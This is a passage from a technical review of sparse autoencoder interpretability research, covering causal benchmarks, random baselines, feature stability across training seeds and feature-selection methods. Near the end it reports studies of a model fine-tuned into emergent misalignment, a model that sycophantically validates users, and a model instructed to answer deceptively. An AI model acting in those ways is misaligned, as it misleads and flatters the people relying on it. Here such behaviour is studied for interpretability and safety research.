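| SAE features | 70 (89) | 54 (70) | 74 (94) | 55 (67) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
| Whole vector | 63 (100) | 43 (74) | 68 (100) | 47 (72) | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |

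SAE features score on average 9 to 14 points below neurons on ARC and 1 to 4 points below them on RAVEL, a task about the country, continent and language of cities. They don't have a higher average than neurons on any variable where Mueller and colleagues tested both.

On arithmetic, trained directions, neurons and SAE features all score between 31 and 33 in Gemma. Mueller and colleagues describe these results as at chance, so they don't show which units are better. Gemma processes a number one digit at a time, while Llama processes it as a single token, and only Llama shows faint signs of a carry variable. Llama's scores follow the usual order, with 54 for trained directions, 47 for neurons and 38 for SAE features.

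Even the evidence that Llama represents a carry may be misleading. When the prompt pairs differed only in the carry, swapping units at the last token seemed to work well in the middle layers. But the tens digit of the answer always changed with the carry in those pairs, so the units may have held that digit instead. With randomly chosen pairs, the swap failed completely. Interchange intervention accuracy therefore depends heavily on whether the pairs separate the variable from everything that varies with it.

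### Reconstruction error and the purpose of SAEs

Part of the gap on ARC probably comes from reconstruction error. When Mueller and colleagues swap SAE features, they keep the error from the base prompt, as Cunningham and colleagues did, so even swapping every feature leaves part of the base prompt's activation in place.

The best-layer scores for the ARC answer fit this explanation. In the last layer, at the last token, swapping the whole vector has to succeed, because the model's next-token prediction depends on nothing else. A mask over neurons can come close to this by switching every neuron on, and its best score on Gemma is 99. The best score for a mask over SAE features is 89, even though it can also switch every feature on. The ten-point gap is probably due mostly to the SAE's reconstruction error, though a poorly trained mask could also contribute, since Mueller and colleagues didn't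 tune the methods exhaustively.

The effect of the error is harder to judge for the position variable, where a method has to separate the position from the answer. Some of the position information may lie in the error, or the features may mix it with the answer. Letting the mask swap the error vector as an additional unit would help distinguish these explanations. If the SAE scores then rose to match the neuron scores, the problem would be the information the SAE leaves out rather than how it divides up the rest.

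Defenders of SAEs also object that MIB tests variables chosen in advance, while SAEs are meant for discovering variables nobody has thought of. Mueller and colleagues limit their conclusion to known variables. The objection is fair when SAEs are compared with DAS, which can't start until a person has named a variable and written prompt pairs for it. It is much weaker when they are compared with neurons, which also exist before anyone chooses a task and did better than SAE features with the same kind of mask.

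The remaining advantage of SAE features is that people can interpret them, which MIB doesn't measure. The human ratings collected by Marks and colleagues clearly favour features, but some neurons are also interpretable in context. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* traces how a model gets from a city to the capital of its state. Without training a dictionary, it identifies small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as mapping the city to the state, and shows that steering them can change the model's output.

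Later entries to the benchmark have widened the gap between SAE features and the best method. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open competition in which one team entered two non-linear extensions of DAS. The simpler extension scored 84 on the continent variable of RAVEL with Llama, compared with 75 for DAS and 64 for SAE features. On the country variable, the scores were 70, 58 and 50. The extension did not improve on DAS for the carry variable.

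These gains may reflect what the method learned from its training pairs. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible function can learn the variable itself and then appear to find it in a model that never computes it. Nobody entered a new SAE method, so the competition did not test whether better SAEs would close the gap.

### Supervised dictionaries on indirect object identification

SAEs did considerably better in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025), which tested them on indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. In this task, the model should continue a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had identified the attention heads that perform the task and the information they pass on, so Makelov and colleagues could describe each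 prompt by three attributes known to matter: the indirect object (Mary), the repeated name (John), and which of the two comes first.

From these attributes they built a dictionary by hand. The vector for "the indirect object is Mary" is the average activation on prompts where that is true, minus the average over all prompts:

$$\mathbf{u}_{IO=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{a}(p)\mid IO(p)=\text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{a}(p)]$$

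The activation on any prompt is approximately the overall average plus one vector per attribute. To change Mary to Mike, one subtracts the Mary vector and adds the Mike vector. This works like swapping one SAE feature for another, except that each vector has the same size on every prompt.

Edit accuracy measures whether an edit has the right effect. The experimenter runs the model once with the edited activation and once with the activation taken from the same prompt with Mike in place of Mary. Edit accuracy is the share of cases in which the two runs predict the same next token. Makelov and colleagues edited groups of heads with a shared role, since a single head has little effect. If both patches were too weak to change the prediction, the runs would still count as agreeing.

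An SAE has no feature labelled "the indirect object is Mary", and may spread that information over several features. Makelov and colleagues therefore let a search choose the features. Let $\mathbf{a}_s$ be the activation to edit and $\mathbf{a}_t$ the one on the changed prompt. The search removes a set $R$ of the features active in the first and adds a set $A$ of those active in the second, with at most $k$ features in total, so as to minimise

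$$\Big\| \mathbf{a}_s - \sum_{i\in R}\alpha_i\mathbf{u}_i + \sum_{i\in A}\beta_i\mathbf{u}_i - \mathbf{a}_t \Big\|_2$$

Here $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are the features' coefficients on the two prompts. The main comparison uses $k=2$, which normally means removing one feature and adding another, as in the supervised edit.

An SAE could pass this test without separating the attributes. If it had a dedicated feature for every combination of two names and their order, swapping one feature would change both names and their order at once, and the edit would still look accurate. To catch this, Makelov and colleagues also measured how much of the SAE's reconstruction the removed features accounted for. A precise edit should remove about as much as the supervised edit does.

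Standard ReLU SAEs did markedly worse than the supervised dictionary. TopK SAEs were competitive with it while using only three active features per activation, the same number as the dictionary. Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a feature is active and how large its coefficient should be, were also competitive. When the experimenters chose features by how well their activity matched a name or position, instead of by the search, SAEs did somewhat worse relative to the dictionary.

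This shows that an SAE can learn units about as useful for editing as those a well-informed person would build, but the conditions were favourable. The search has access to the activation on the changed prompt when it picks features, while the supervised edit uses the same two vectors every time. More importantly, Makelov and colleagues trained their gated and TopK SAEs only on sentences from the task. ReLU SAEs did even worse when trained on ordinary web text than when trained on the task, and for some attributes an edit of 32 features still failed.

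The training data may explain part of the disagreement with MIB, which uses general-purpose SAEs. An SAE trained only on sentences about John and Mary can use its whole dictionary for names and positions. But this training sacrifices much of the advantage claimed for SAEs, because someone has to choose the task beforehand. Makelov and colleagues add that their attributes, like the variables in MIB, were imposed by people.

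A further control was an SAE whose feature directions stayed at their random starting values while the rest of it trained. Edits with this SAE were significantly worse, so the learned directions do contribute something.

### Dictionaries with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) centres on this sort of control. They first tested SAEs on synthetic data, where they knew the true features. Each activation had 100 entries and combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions, some of which appeared often and others very rarely. All four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance. Yet BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (Matryoshka SAEs learn nested dictionaries) recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, while TopK recovered 43%. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains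 the right directions.

In a real model nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs alongside three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The feature directions are random and never change. Training can only adjust when each feature is active and how strongly.
- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that determine what activates each feature are random and never change. Training can adjust the activation thresholds and the feature directions.
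- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

The soft version came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its directions had barely moved. The argument is that SAEs may do well mainly by making small adjustments to a large random dictionary.

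Korznikov and colleagues tested causal editing with RAVEL. A typical edit replaces some of the feature values for a prompt about Paris with those from a prompt about Tokyo, and a trained mask selects which ones to replace. The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score averages how often the target attribute changes and how often the others stay the same.

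The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Each SAE has 73,728 features, of which about 160 are active at a time. Probing accuracy is how often a simple classifier correctly identifies a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, from the single most relevant feature.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
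| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

If the frozen decoder's random directions follow the spread of the real activations, explained variance rises to 0.57 and probing accuracy to 0.69, but causal editing stays at 0.55. Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe what activates each feature, and tested whether a second model could predict from the description when the feature is active. Fully trained features scored 0.90 and soft-frozen ones 0.88. Even with the frozen encoder, about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

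The headline claim that random baselines match trained SAEs at causal editing holds only for the soft-frozen decoder, which scores 0.73 against the trained SAE's 0.72. The truly frozen versions score well below it, and the raw scores understate the gap because an edit that leaves the model's answers unchanged still scores 0.5, the average of 0 for changing the target and 1 for preserving the rest. The trained SAE scores 0.22 above that level, the frozen encoder 0.14 and the frozen decoder 0.06.

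The same floor helps explain the results elsewhere. On layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, fully trained SAEs score only 0.51 to 0.53, so a baseline can match them with hardly any success at editing. Across all models, SAE types and ways of drawing the random values, the trained SAE was significantly better at editing in 20 of 30 comparisons. The ten exceptions are all six comparisons with a soft-frozen decoder and four with JumpReLU SAEs on layer 19, where the trained SAE scores 0.51.

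### How random is a soft-frozen dictionary?

This case therefore depends largely on whether a soft-frozen dictionary counts as random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true feature lying within the allowed range of any starting direction is below $10^{-315}$, and conclude that the soft-frozen SAE can't align its directions with arbitrary meaningful features.

That calculation sets a high bar for alignment, though. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start $\mathbf{r}$ has the form

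$$\mathbf{v} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ can be any direction at right angles to $\mathbf{r}$. Training is free to choose $\mathbf{u}$. Since a random start is almost at right angles to any given feature, $\mathbf{v}$ can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A soft-frozen direction can thus contain a great deal of learned information, along with a large random part that may do little when the experimenter patches it.

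Korznikov and colleagues also varied the limit, and their scores are consistent with this reading. The middle column follows from the geometry.

| Required cosine with random start | Highest possible cosine with a chosen feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | 1 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen decoder) | about 0.02 | 0.56 |

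Editing gets worse the less the directions are allowed to learn, and the largest drop comes when they are frozen entirely. The first few differences are small compared with the variation between seeds, which is about 0.04 to 0.05. Still, the frozen decoder result agrees with the control by Makelov and colleagues. In both studies, learned directions are clearly better for editing than random ones. Korznikov and colleagues also find that the directions need to be only partly right to get the full score.

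### Weak features or weak metrics

When SAE features only tie with a baseline, the features may be poor or the test may be too easy. Korznikov and colleagues favour the second explanation and describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a verdict against SAEs. In probing, for example, some of the tens of thousands of features will correlate with a concept such as sentiment by chance, and the test uses only the best one.

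*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* further supports this reading. In many settings, SAEs trained on Pythia models with random weights, which had learned nothing from text, got interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those from trained models. Such scores therefore can't show that an SAE has found something the model learned. The experiment doesn't establish whether the same is true of causal effects.

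If a partly random dictionary can match an SAE's score because the metric is weak, the score is still not evidence for the SAE's features. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the frozen versions alongside any new SAE and reporting the gap on each metric. For patching, the size of the edit probably matters too. The RAVEL mask can combine many features, so even random directions might add up to something useful, while Makelov and colleagues allowed only two. Repeating the comparison on the circuits of Marks and colleagues would be a demanding test. If a frozen dictionary gave equally small circuits for subject-verb agreement, their size would no longer be evidence for learned features.

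## The case for relying only on features that recur across training runs

If an SAE feature doesn't recur when the SAE is retrained with a different seed, it is much less clear that the model itself uses that feature, even if zeroing it changes the output. Suppose a researcher zeroes one feature and the model stops predicting "are" after "The teachers". The researcher concludes that the model uses this feature to track whether the subject is plural. A colleague then trains another SAE on the same activations with a different seed and finds no similar feature. The language model is the same in both cases, so the feature must depend partly on the SAE's seed.

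Researchers who take the third position therefore trust a causal claim about an SAE feature only if another training run also produces that feature, or a group of features that covers the same directions. How many claims meet this standard depends on how researchers define "the same feature".

### Matching features between dictionaries

Researchers match features by the cosine similarity of their directions. The simplest method gives each feature its most similar counterpart in the other dictionary, even if several features end up with the same one. One-to-one matching uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. The two methods can disagree, as in this invented example with features A and B in one dictionary and X and Y in the other:

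| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Both A and B are most similar to X, so the simple method finds a close counterpart for each. One-to-one matching pairs A with Y and B with X because that gives a higher total similarity (0.60 + 0.90 rather than 0.95 + 0.20), but it leaves A with a much less similar partner. In real dictionaries such conflicts are rare, and the two methods give nearly the same results.

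Most studies count two features as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. Such a match almost never occurs by chance, since two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) checked this by randomly rotating one dictionary, which preserves the angles between its own features. After the rotation, no pair of features across the two dictionaries reached 0.7.

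The cutoff is still fairly loose. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so about half of the squared length of a feature that just passes comes from a direction perpendicular to its match. Many matches are much closer. Lim and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.90 between the activations of recurring features and those of their matches, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match. But similar directions and activations don't guarantee similar effects, and *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also reporting how many matched pairs pass a test on the model's output.

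### How many features two runs share

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs on the sixth MLP block of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Paulo and Belrose then matched features one-to-one between the SAEs, and the similarities formed two clusters, one of close matches and one of largely unrelated pairs. They called a feature shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 on both. Only 42% of features were shared.

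Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight. Two runs on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30% of their features. The overlap fell as dictionaries grew or as more features were active at once, and rose with longer training.

Some features without a match were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could predict its activity from that description with a score of 0.87 out of 1. The feature it was paired with in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of 0.10 and responded to something unrelated. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

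### The argument for a consistency standard

*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) draws a more demanding conclusion from the same problem. It argues that steering, ablation and similar methods already assume that the target feature is well defined, so researchers should measure whether it is. If features change from run to run, researchers can't replicate circuits built from them and have to interpret each new SAE's dictionary from scratch. The paper accepts that one run is enough for exploration, but calls for a measured level of stability for claims about causation or safety. It also asks researchers to report stability routinely alongside reconstruction error.

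Their metric is the average similarity of two dictionaries of $n$ features under the best one-to-one matching $M$:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\frac{|\langle \mathbf{v}_i,\mathbf{v}'_j\rangle|}{\|\mathbf{v}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{v}'_j\|}$$

A TopK SAE with 16,384 features on the residual stream of Pythia-160M scored about 0.80. Song and colleagues present this as evidence that high consistency is achievable, whereas Paulo and Belrose were pessimistic. But Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest consistency, so ordinary SAEs may score lower. The average also doesn't show how many features recur. If half the features matched perfectly and the other half had a cosine of 0.6, the score would be 0.80.

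Similarity varied with how often a feature was active. The rarest features, active on at most about two tokens per million, had an average similarity of 0.51 to their matches, while the most common ones averaged 0.96. Similar directions also tended to have similar meanings. When a language model rated how well the descriptions of paired features agreed, pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3 out of 10, and pairs with a cosine similarity near 0.1 averaged 1.7.

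### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

Two or three runs can show how much dictionaries overlap, but they say little about any single feature. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features, with 64 active per token, and only the starting point differed. For each feature $i$ in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7:

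$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a match for feature } i}{95}$$

In the dictionaries that Gerasimov and colleagues compared, the estimated probability that a feature reappears in a new run averaged about 0.75, so two of these dictionaries share about three quarters of their features. That is much more than Paulo and Belrose found, probably in part because the dictionaries are smaller and because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder directions.

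Most features had a probability close to 0 or 1. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its probability is at least 0.95 (a match in 91 or more of the other SAEs) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (a match in four or fewer). Around half the features were stable and 8 to 10% were unstable. Stable features often respond to a phrase or a grammatical role, such as "no longer" or reflexive pronouns. Unstable ones more often respond to fragments of spelling, such as words that start with "Tro".

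To find out whether stable or unstable features matter more for the model's predictions, Gerasimov and colleagues set some features' coefficients to zero, replaced the real activation with the resulting reconstruction, and measured the next-token loss. Unstable features are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones) and rarely reach very high values, so the researchers compensated by removing four unstable features for every stable one. Even so, removing the unstable features raised the loss only modestly, while removing the stable ones raised it substantially.

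This is good evidence that stable features account for most of the autoencoder features' effect on the model's output in ordinary text, but weaker evidence that they do so in a patching experiment on a narrow task. A feature for one surname could determine the model's answer whenever that surname appears and still hardly affect an average over all text.

A control experiment also supports filtering features by recurrence. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but some features still got high interpretability scores. Checking for recurrence can therefore expose meaningless features that look plausible to a human reader.

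### How two dictionaries can divide up one plane

An unstable feature might be noise, or it might belong to one of several equally good ways to describe something that every run finds. For example, suppose dictionary A has three features in a plane, pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and dictionary B has three in the same plane, pointing at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either dictionary can reconstruct any vector in the plane perfectly by adding at most two neighbouring features with positive coefficients, but no feature in A has a cosine above 0.5 with any feature in B.

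Now take the activation $\mathbf{x} = (1.5,\ 0.87)$, and suppose the output score is simply its horizontal coordinate, 1.5.

| Dictionary | How it writes **x** | Score after removing the larger feature | Score after removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × (0° feature) + 1 × (120° feature) | −0.5 | 0 |
| B | 2 × (60° feature) + 1 × (300° feature) | 0.5 | 0 |

Removing the larger feature lowers the score by 2 in dictionary A and by 1 in dictionary B. Both numbers are correct, but they depend on how each SAE split the plane into features. Removing both features lowers the score by 1.5 in either dictionary, because it removes everything in the plane. The group therefore supports a causal claim that neither feature supports on its own.

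Gerasimov and colleagues tested this mechanism on synthetic data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in one plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly. The features in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing, even though the SAEs consistently recovered much of the plane.

The real dictionaries behave similarly. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features account for another SAE's unstable features almost as well as they account for the first SAE's own. But this shared space is large. By a measure of effective dimension, unstable features fill roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions (59 to 65%), compared with about 620 for stable features. A causal claim about such a group would cover more than half of the activation space, so researchers would need to find much smaller recurring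 groups, like the plane, to explain a behaviour. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises in this way.

### When the most important features are the least stable

Some features with large effects don't recur across training runs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* ranks GPT-2 features by how much the loss rises when each is set to zero. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of a random 50. Four other models showed the same pattern.

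The cause is a single direction that carries most of the variance in these models, up to 99.9%, because a few activation entries are enormous. TopK SAE training doesn't penalize large coefficients, so the SAE can build this direction from several features that each point partly along it and whose perpendicular parts cancel. The set of features differs between seeds. If a researcher ablates one of these features, the perpendicular parts of the others no longer cancel, and the model's predictions get worse. In four models, removing only the perpendicular part of each top feature reproduced 88 to 100% of the damage. The effect is real, but it depends on how a particular SAE built the direction, so the feature's label can't explain it.

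This seems to contradict the masking test on GPT-2, but the problem features make up only about 1% of a dictionary. Across all features, importance and recurrence have a weak positive correlation, between 0.11 and 0.19. Gerasimov and colleagues also drew features at random from each group instead of taking the most important ones. They normalised the activations before training too, which may have weakened the dominant direction.

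Two simple fixes make more of the top 50 features recur. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share that recur from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. Adding an L1 penalty on the coefficients raised it from 6.4% to 94.9% in GPT-2 and changed sparsity and reconstruction error by less than 1%. Removing the direction had little effect on recurrence in the rest of the dictionary, where 44–68% of features recur.

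### Training dictionaries that agree

More training data makes features more reproducible, but you can't tell from the usual quality scores how much is needed. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the reference's, but only 2% of features strictly matched. At 50 million tokens, 29% matched. Data alone doesn't solve the problem, since about 8% of features were still unstable when Gerasimov and colleagues trained on 10 billion tokens.

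Gerasimov and colleagues also built a more stable dictionary by pooling features from several runs. They removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 features most likely to reappear, and briefly trained the result. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE, and its features were slightly easier to interpret. The main drawback is having to train several SAEs to get one. Scores also fell on two tests that ablate features, from 0.269 to 0.258 for removing an unwanted cue from a classifier, and from 0.107 to 0.090 for disrupting one classifier without affecting others.

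Another option is to penalise large weights during training, which Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tried on layer 3 of Pythia-70M in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*. The share of active features that recurred under the strict rule of Paulo and Belrose rose from under 2% to about 35%. But about 90% of the dictionary's features stopped activating, leaving 1,699 of 16,384, so the number of recurring features grew much less than their share did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary.

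They also tested steering, which adds a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. The penalty raised the success rate from 6.3% to 13.0%, counting only features for which a language model could produce a valid description. That included all 300 features sampled from the ordinary SAE, but only 185 of the 300 sampled from the SAE trained with the penalty. If the other 115 count as failures, the rate with the penalty is 8%. The share of features that recurred without the penalty was also unusually low. In an SAE that Lim and colleagues trained on the same layer, 64% of the features recurred in both of their other runs, though under a looser matching rule. A better training recipe may therefore achieve much of what the penalty does.

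*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* approaches the problem through theory, and proves that two SAEs must nearly agree under four conditions. Both must reconstruct the activations well, the training data must cover the possible activations densely, and features must occur in varied combinations. The fourth condition is that features which occur together must be distinct enough. For the sets of features that real inputs activate, this means

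$$\left|\frac{\|D\mathbf{z}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{z}\|^2} - 1\right| \le \delta$$

where $\mathbf{z}$ is the list of coefficients, $D$ holds the feature directions, and $\delta$ is small. It holds if the features are nearly at right angles to each other.

The last condition is needed because a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable coefficients. If every run found all six features in the plane, the dictionaries would be identical, but one SAE could still reconstruct $\mathbf{x}$ from the features at 0 and 120 degrees and another from those at 60 and 300. Patching changes coefficients, so patching the two SAEs would again give different results.

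The paper tests three changes to a TopK SAE, adding one at a time. AbsTopK allows negative coefficients, iSAE also penalises overlap between features that are active together, and iSAE-ME also computes the coefficients in several steps. On Pythia-160M, with 40 active features per token, the results were:

| SAE | Reconstruction error | Similarity of matched directions | Overlap of active features | Removing an unwanted cue |
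|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.381 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.330 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.348 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.293 |

An overlap of 0.398 means that two TopK SAEs share about 23 of the 40 features active on a typical token. AbsTopK raises this to about 31. The most elaborate version is almost perfectly consistent on simple synthetic data but less consistent than the original on Pythia. It also takes 10 to 15% longer to train. All three versions score lower than TopK at removing an unwanted cue by ablation, possibly because zero no longer clearly means that a feature is absent when coefficients can be negative.

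In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replaced the encoder by solving for the best coefficients separately for each input. Across four small language and vision models, matched directions had an average similarity of 0.84, and their coefficients had an average correlation of 0.78. Compared with the best of six existing types of SAE, the score for directions was only 1.9% higher, but the score for coefficients was 13.3% higher. The method needs more computation, and Choi and colleagues haven't shown that it works on models with billions of parameters.

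Researchers with only one dictionary can still estimate which features would recur. Lim and colleagues trained a simple classifier on six statistics from a single run. Given one stable and one unstable feature, it ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% using activation frequency alone. The best single predictor was whether a feature had close neighbours in its own dictionary. Features with close neighbours tended to be more stable, although Lim and colleagues had expected the isolated ones to be.

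### What the rule might throw away

The main objection is that a feature can fail to recur and still be useful. In one of the synthetic tests by Song and colleagues, the SAE had twice as many features as the data. The learned directions matched the true ones with an average similarity of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77, because different runs could learn different good approximations. Rare features are also less likely to recur, and some may be what a researcher is looking for.

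The pooled dictionary offers some evidence for this objection. Gerasimov and colleagues started it with features that were fairly likely to recur, but brief training made some of them less likely to recur. They take this as a sign that less stable directions can help with reconstruction. However, a dictionary built only from the least stable features did worse than one that started from random values and trained for the same time.

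Recurrence doesn't prove that a feature belongs to the model, because SAEs with the same design and data can share errors. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept the training data in the same order across runs, and Lim and colleagues say this probably makes features easier to match.

Most of the objection no longer applies if researchers use the rule to limit their claims but keep unstable features in the dictionary. They can still patch an unstable feature and report the result as specific to that SAE, or look for a group of features that recurs. Deleting unstable features does more harm, because whatever they represented becomes reconstruction error, which nobody can interpret and which feature patches usually leave unchanged.

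## Which selection methods find features with causal effects

All three positions draw on experiments with preselected features. Patching every feature would take a lot of compute, so researchers usually score each one with a faster method and patch only the highest-scoring ones. If patching those features has little effect, the dictionary may lack useful features, or the score may have ranked them too low.

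Five kinds of score are common:

| Selection rule | Score for feature $i$ | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Activation difference | Average coefficient on one set of inputs minus the average on another | One forward pass per input, for all features at once |
| Attribution | Gradient of the output score times the change in the coefficient | Two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, for all features at once |
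| Learned mask | A switch $a_i$ between 0 and 1, set by training | Often hundreds of training steps |
| Output score | Change in the model's predictions when feature $i$ is amplified | One forward pass per feature |
| Label | Match between a description of the feature and the topic of interest | One written description per feature |

### Activation difference and attribution

Suppose feature A's coefficient differs by 4 between two prompts, and feature B's by only 0.5, but the output score is much more sensitive to B:

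| Feature | Change in coefficient | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Activation difference ranks feature A first by a factor of 8, while attribution ranks feature B first by a factor of 15. If the gradients stay roughly constant, the attribution ranking is correct, and patching feature A will hardly change the output.

Activation difference selects any feature whose coefficients differ between the two sets of prompts, whether or not the model uses it. For example, it might select a feature that responds to question marks because one set happens to contain more questions. Many researchers divide the difference by the spread of the coefficients to get Cohen's d. This stops features with large coefficients from dominating the list, but it doesn't remove irrelevant ones.

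Ranking by gradient alone has the opposite problem. A feature with a gradient of 3 would rank above both A and B even if it were inactive on both prompts, in which case patching it would change nothing. Attribution avoids both problems, but it can give a low score to a feature that has a causal effect if the gradient is near zero at the feature's current value.

### OpenAI's comparison of the two rules

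Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI compared attribution with activation difference in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. They first studied a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. The model also behaved badly in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. They collected 35 pairs of completions, one misaligned and one aligned, from prompts that sometimes produced each kind.

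For each completion, they estimated how much its loss would rise if a feature's direction were set to its average value at token $t$ of the prompt:

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(\mathbf{g}_t\cdot\mathbf{v}_i)\,\big((\mathbf{x}_t-\bar{\mathbf{x}})\cdot\mathbf{v}_i\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{g}_t$ is the gradient of the completion's loss with respect to the activation $\mathbf{x}_t$, and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average activation over many prompts. They averaged this over the prompt's tokens, subtracted the aligned completion's result from the misaligned completion's, and averaged the differences over the pairs. Both completions follow the same prompt, so the activations on the prompt are identical and only the gradients differ.

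They kept the 100 features with the largest attribution difference. For comparison, they took the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one. They then tested every feature on both lists by steering, suppressing it in the misaligned model to see whether behaviour improved and amplifying it in the aligned model to see whether behaviour got worse. GPT-5 graded the new completions.

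The attribution list contained more features that could steer the models in either direction, and their average effect was larger. The result was the same in the second case, which used 148 pairs of completions from a model that sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

The same feature topped the attribution list in both cases and had the strongest steering effect of any feature on either list. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature, and its direction promotes words such as "outrage" and "screaming". Its top activating texts are mostly political argument, so someone looking for a feature about health advice or flattery would probably not have chosen it.

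This is good evidence for attribution because steering tests the features on newly generated text, without using the gradient. But the two lists differ in their data as well as their selection rule, since one comes from comparing completions from a single model and the other from comparing two models. A cleaner test would apply both rules to the same completions.

The method also projects the activation onto each feature's direction instead of using the coefficient computed by the SAE's encoder. Suppose one feature has a coefficient of 5, and a second has a coefficient of 0 but a direction with a cosine of 0.6 to the first. The second feature's projection is then 3, so it can get a high score even though it is inactive. Steering can't reveal this because it also uses only the direction. The study therefore shows that attribution finds useful directions in the dictionary, but those features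 may not have been active when the model misbehaved.

### Learned masks

Learning a mask means training its switches $a_i$ together, with a penalty that keeps most of them near zero. Unlike the other rules, this method can account for how features work in combination.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, trained a mask to find the features behind a linear probe for truth. The probe reads activations from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model follows an instruction to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. With $\mathbf{w}$ for the probe's weights, $p$ for its output and $s$ for the spread of that output, the training minimises the average over all statements of

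$$\left(\frac{\sum_i a_i f_i\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}_i)-p}{s}\right)^2+\lambda\sum_i a_i$$

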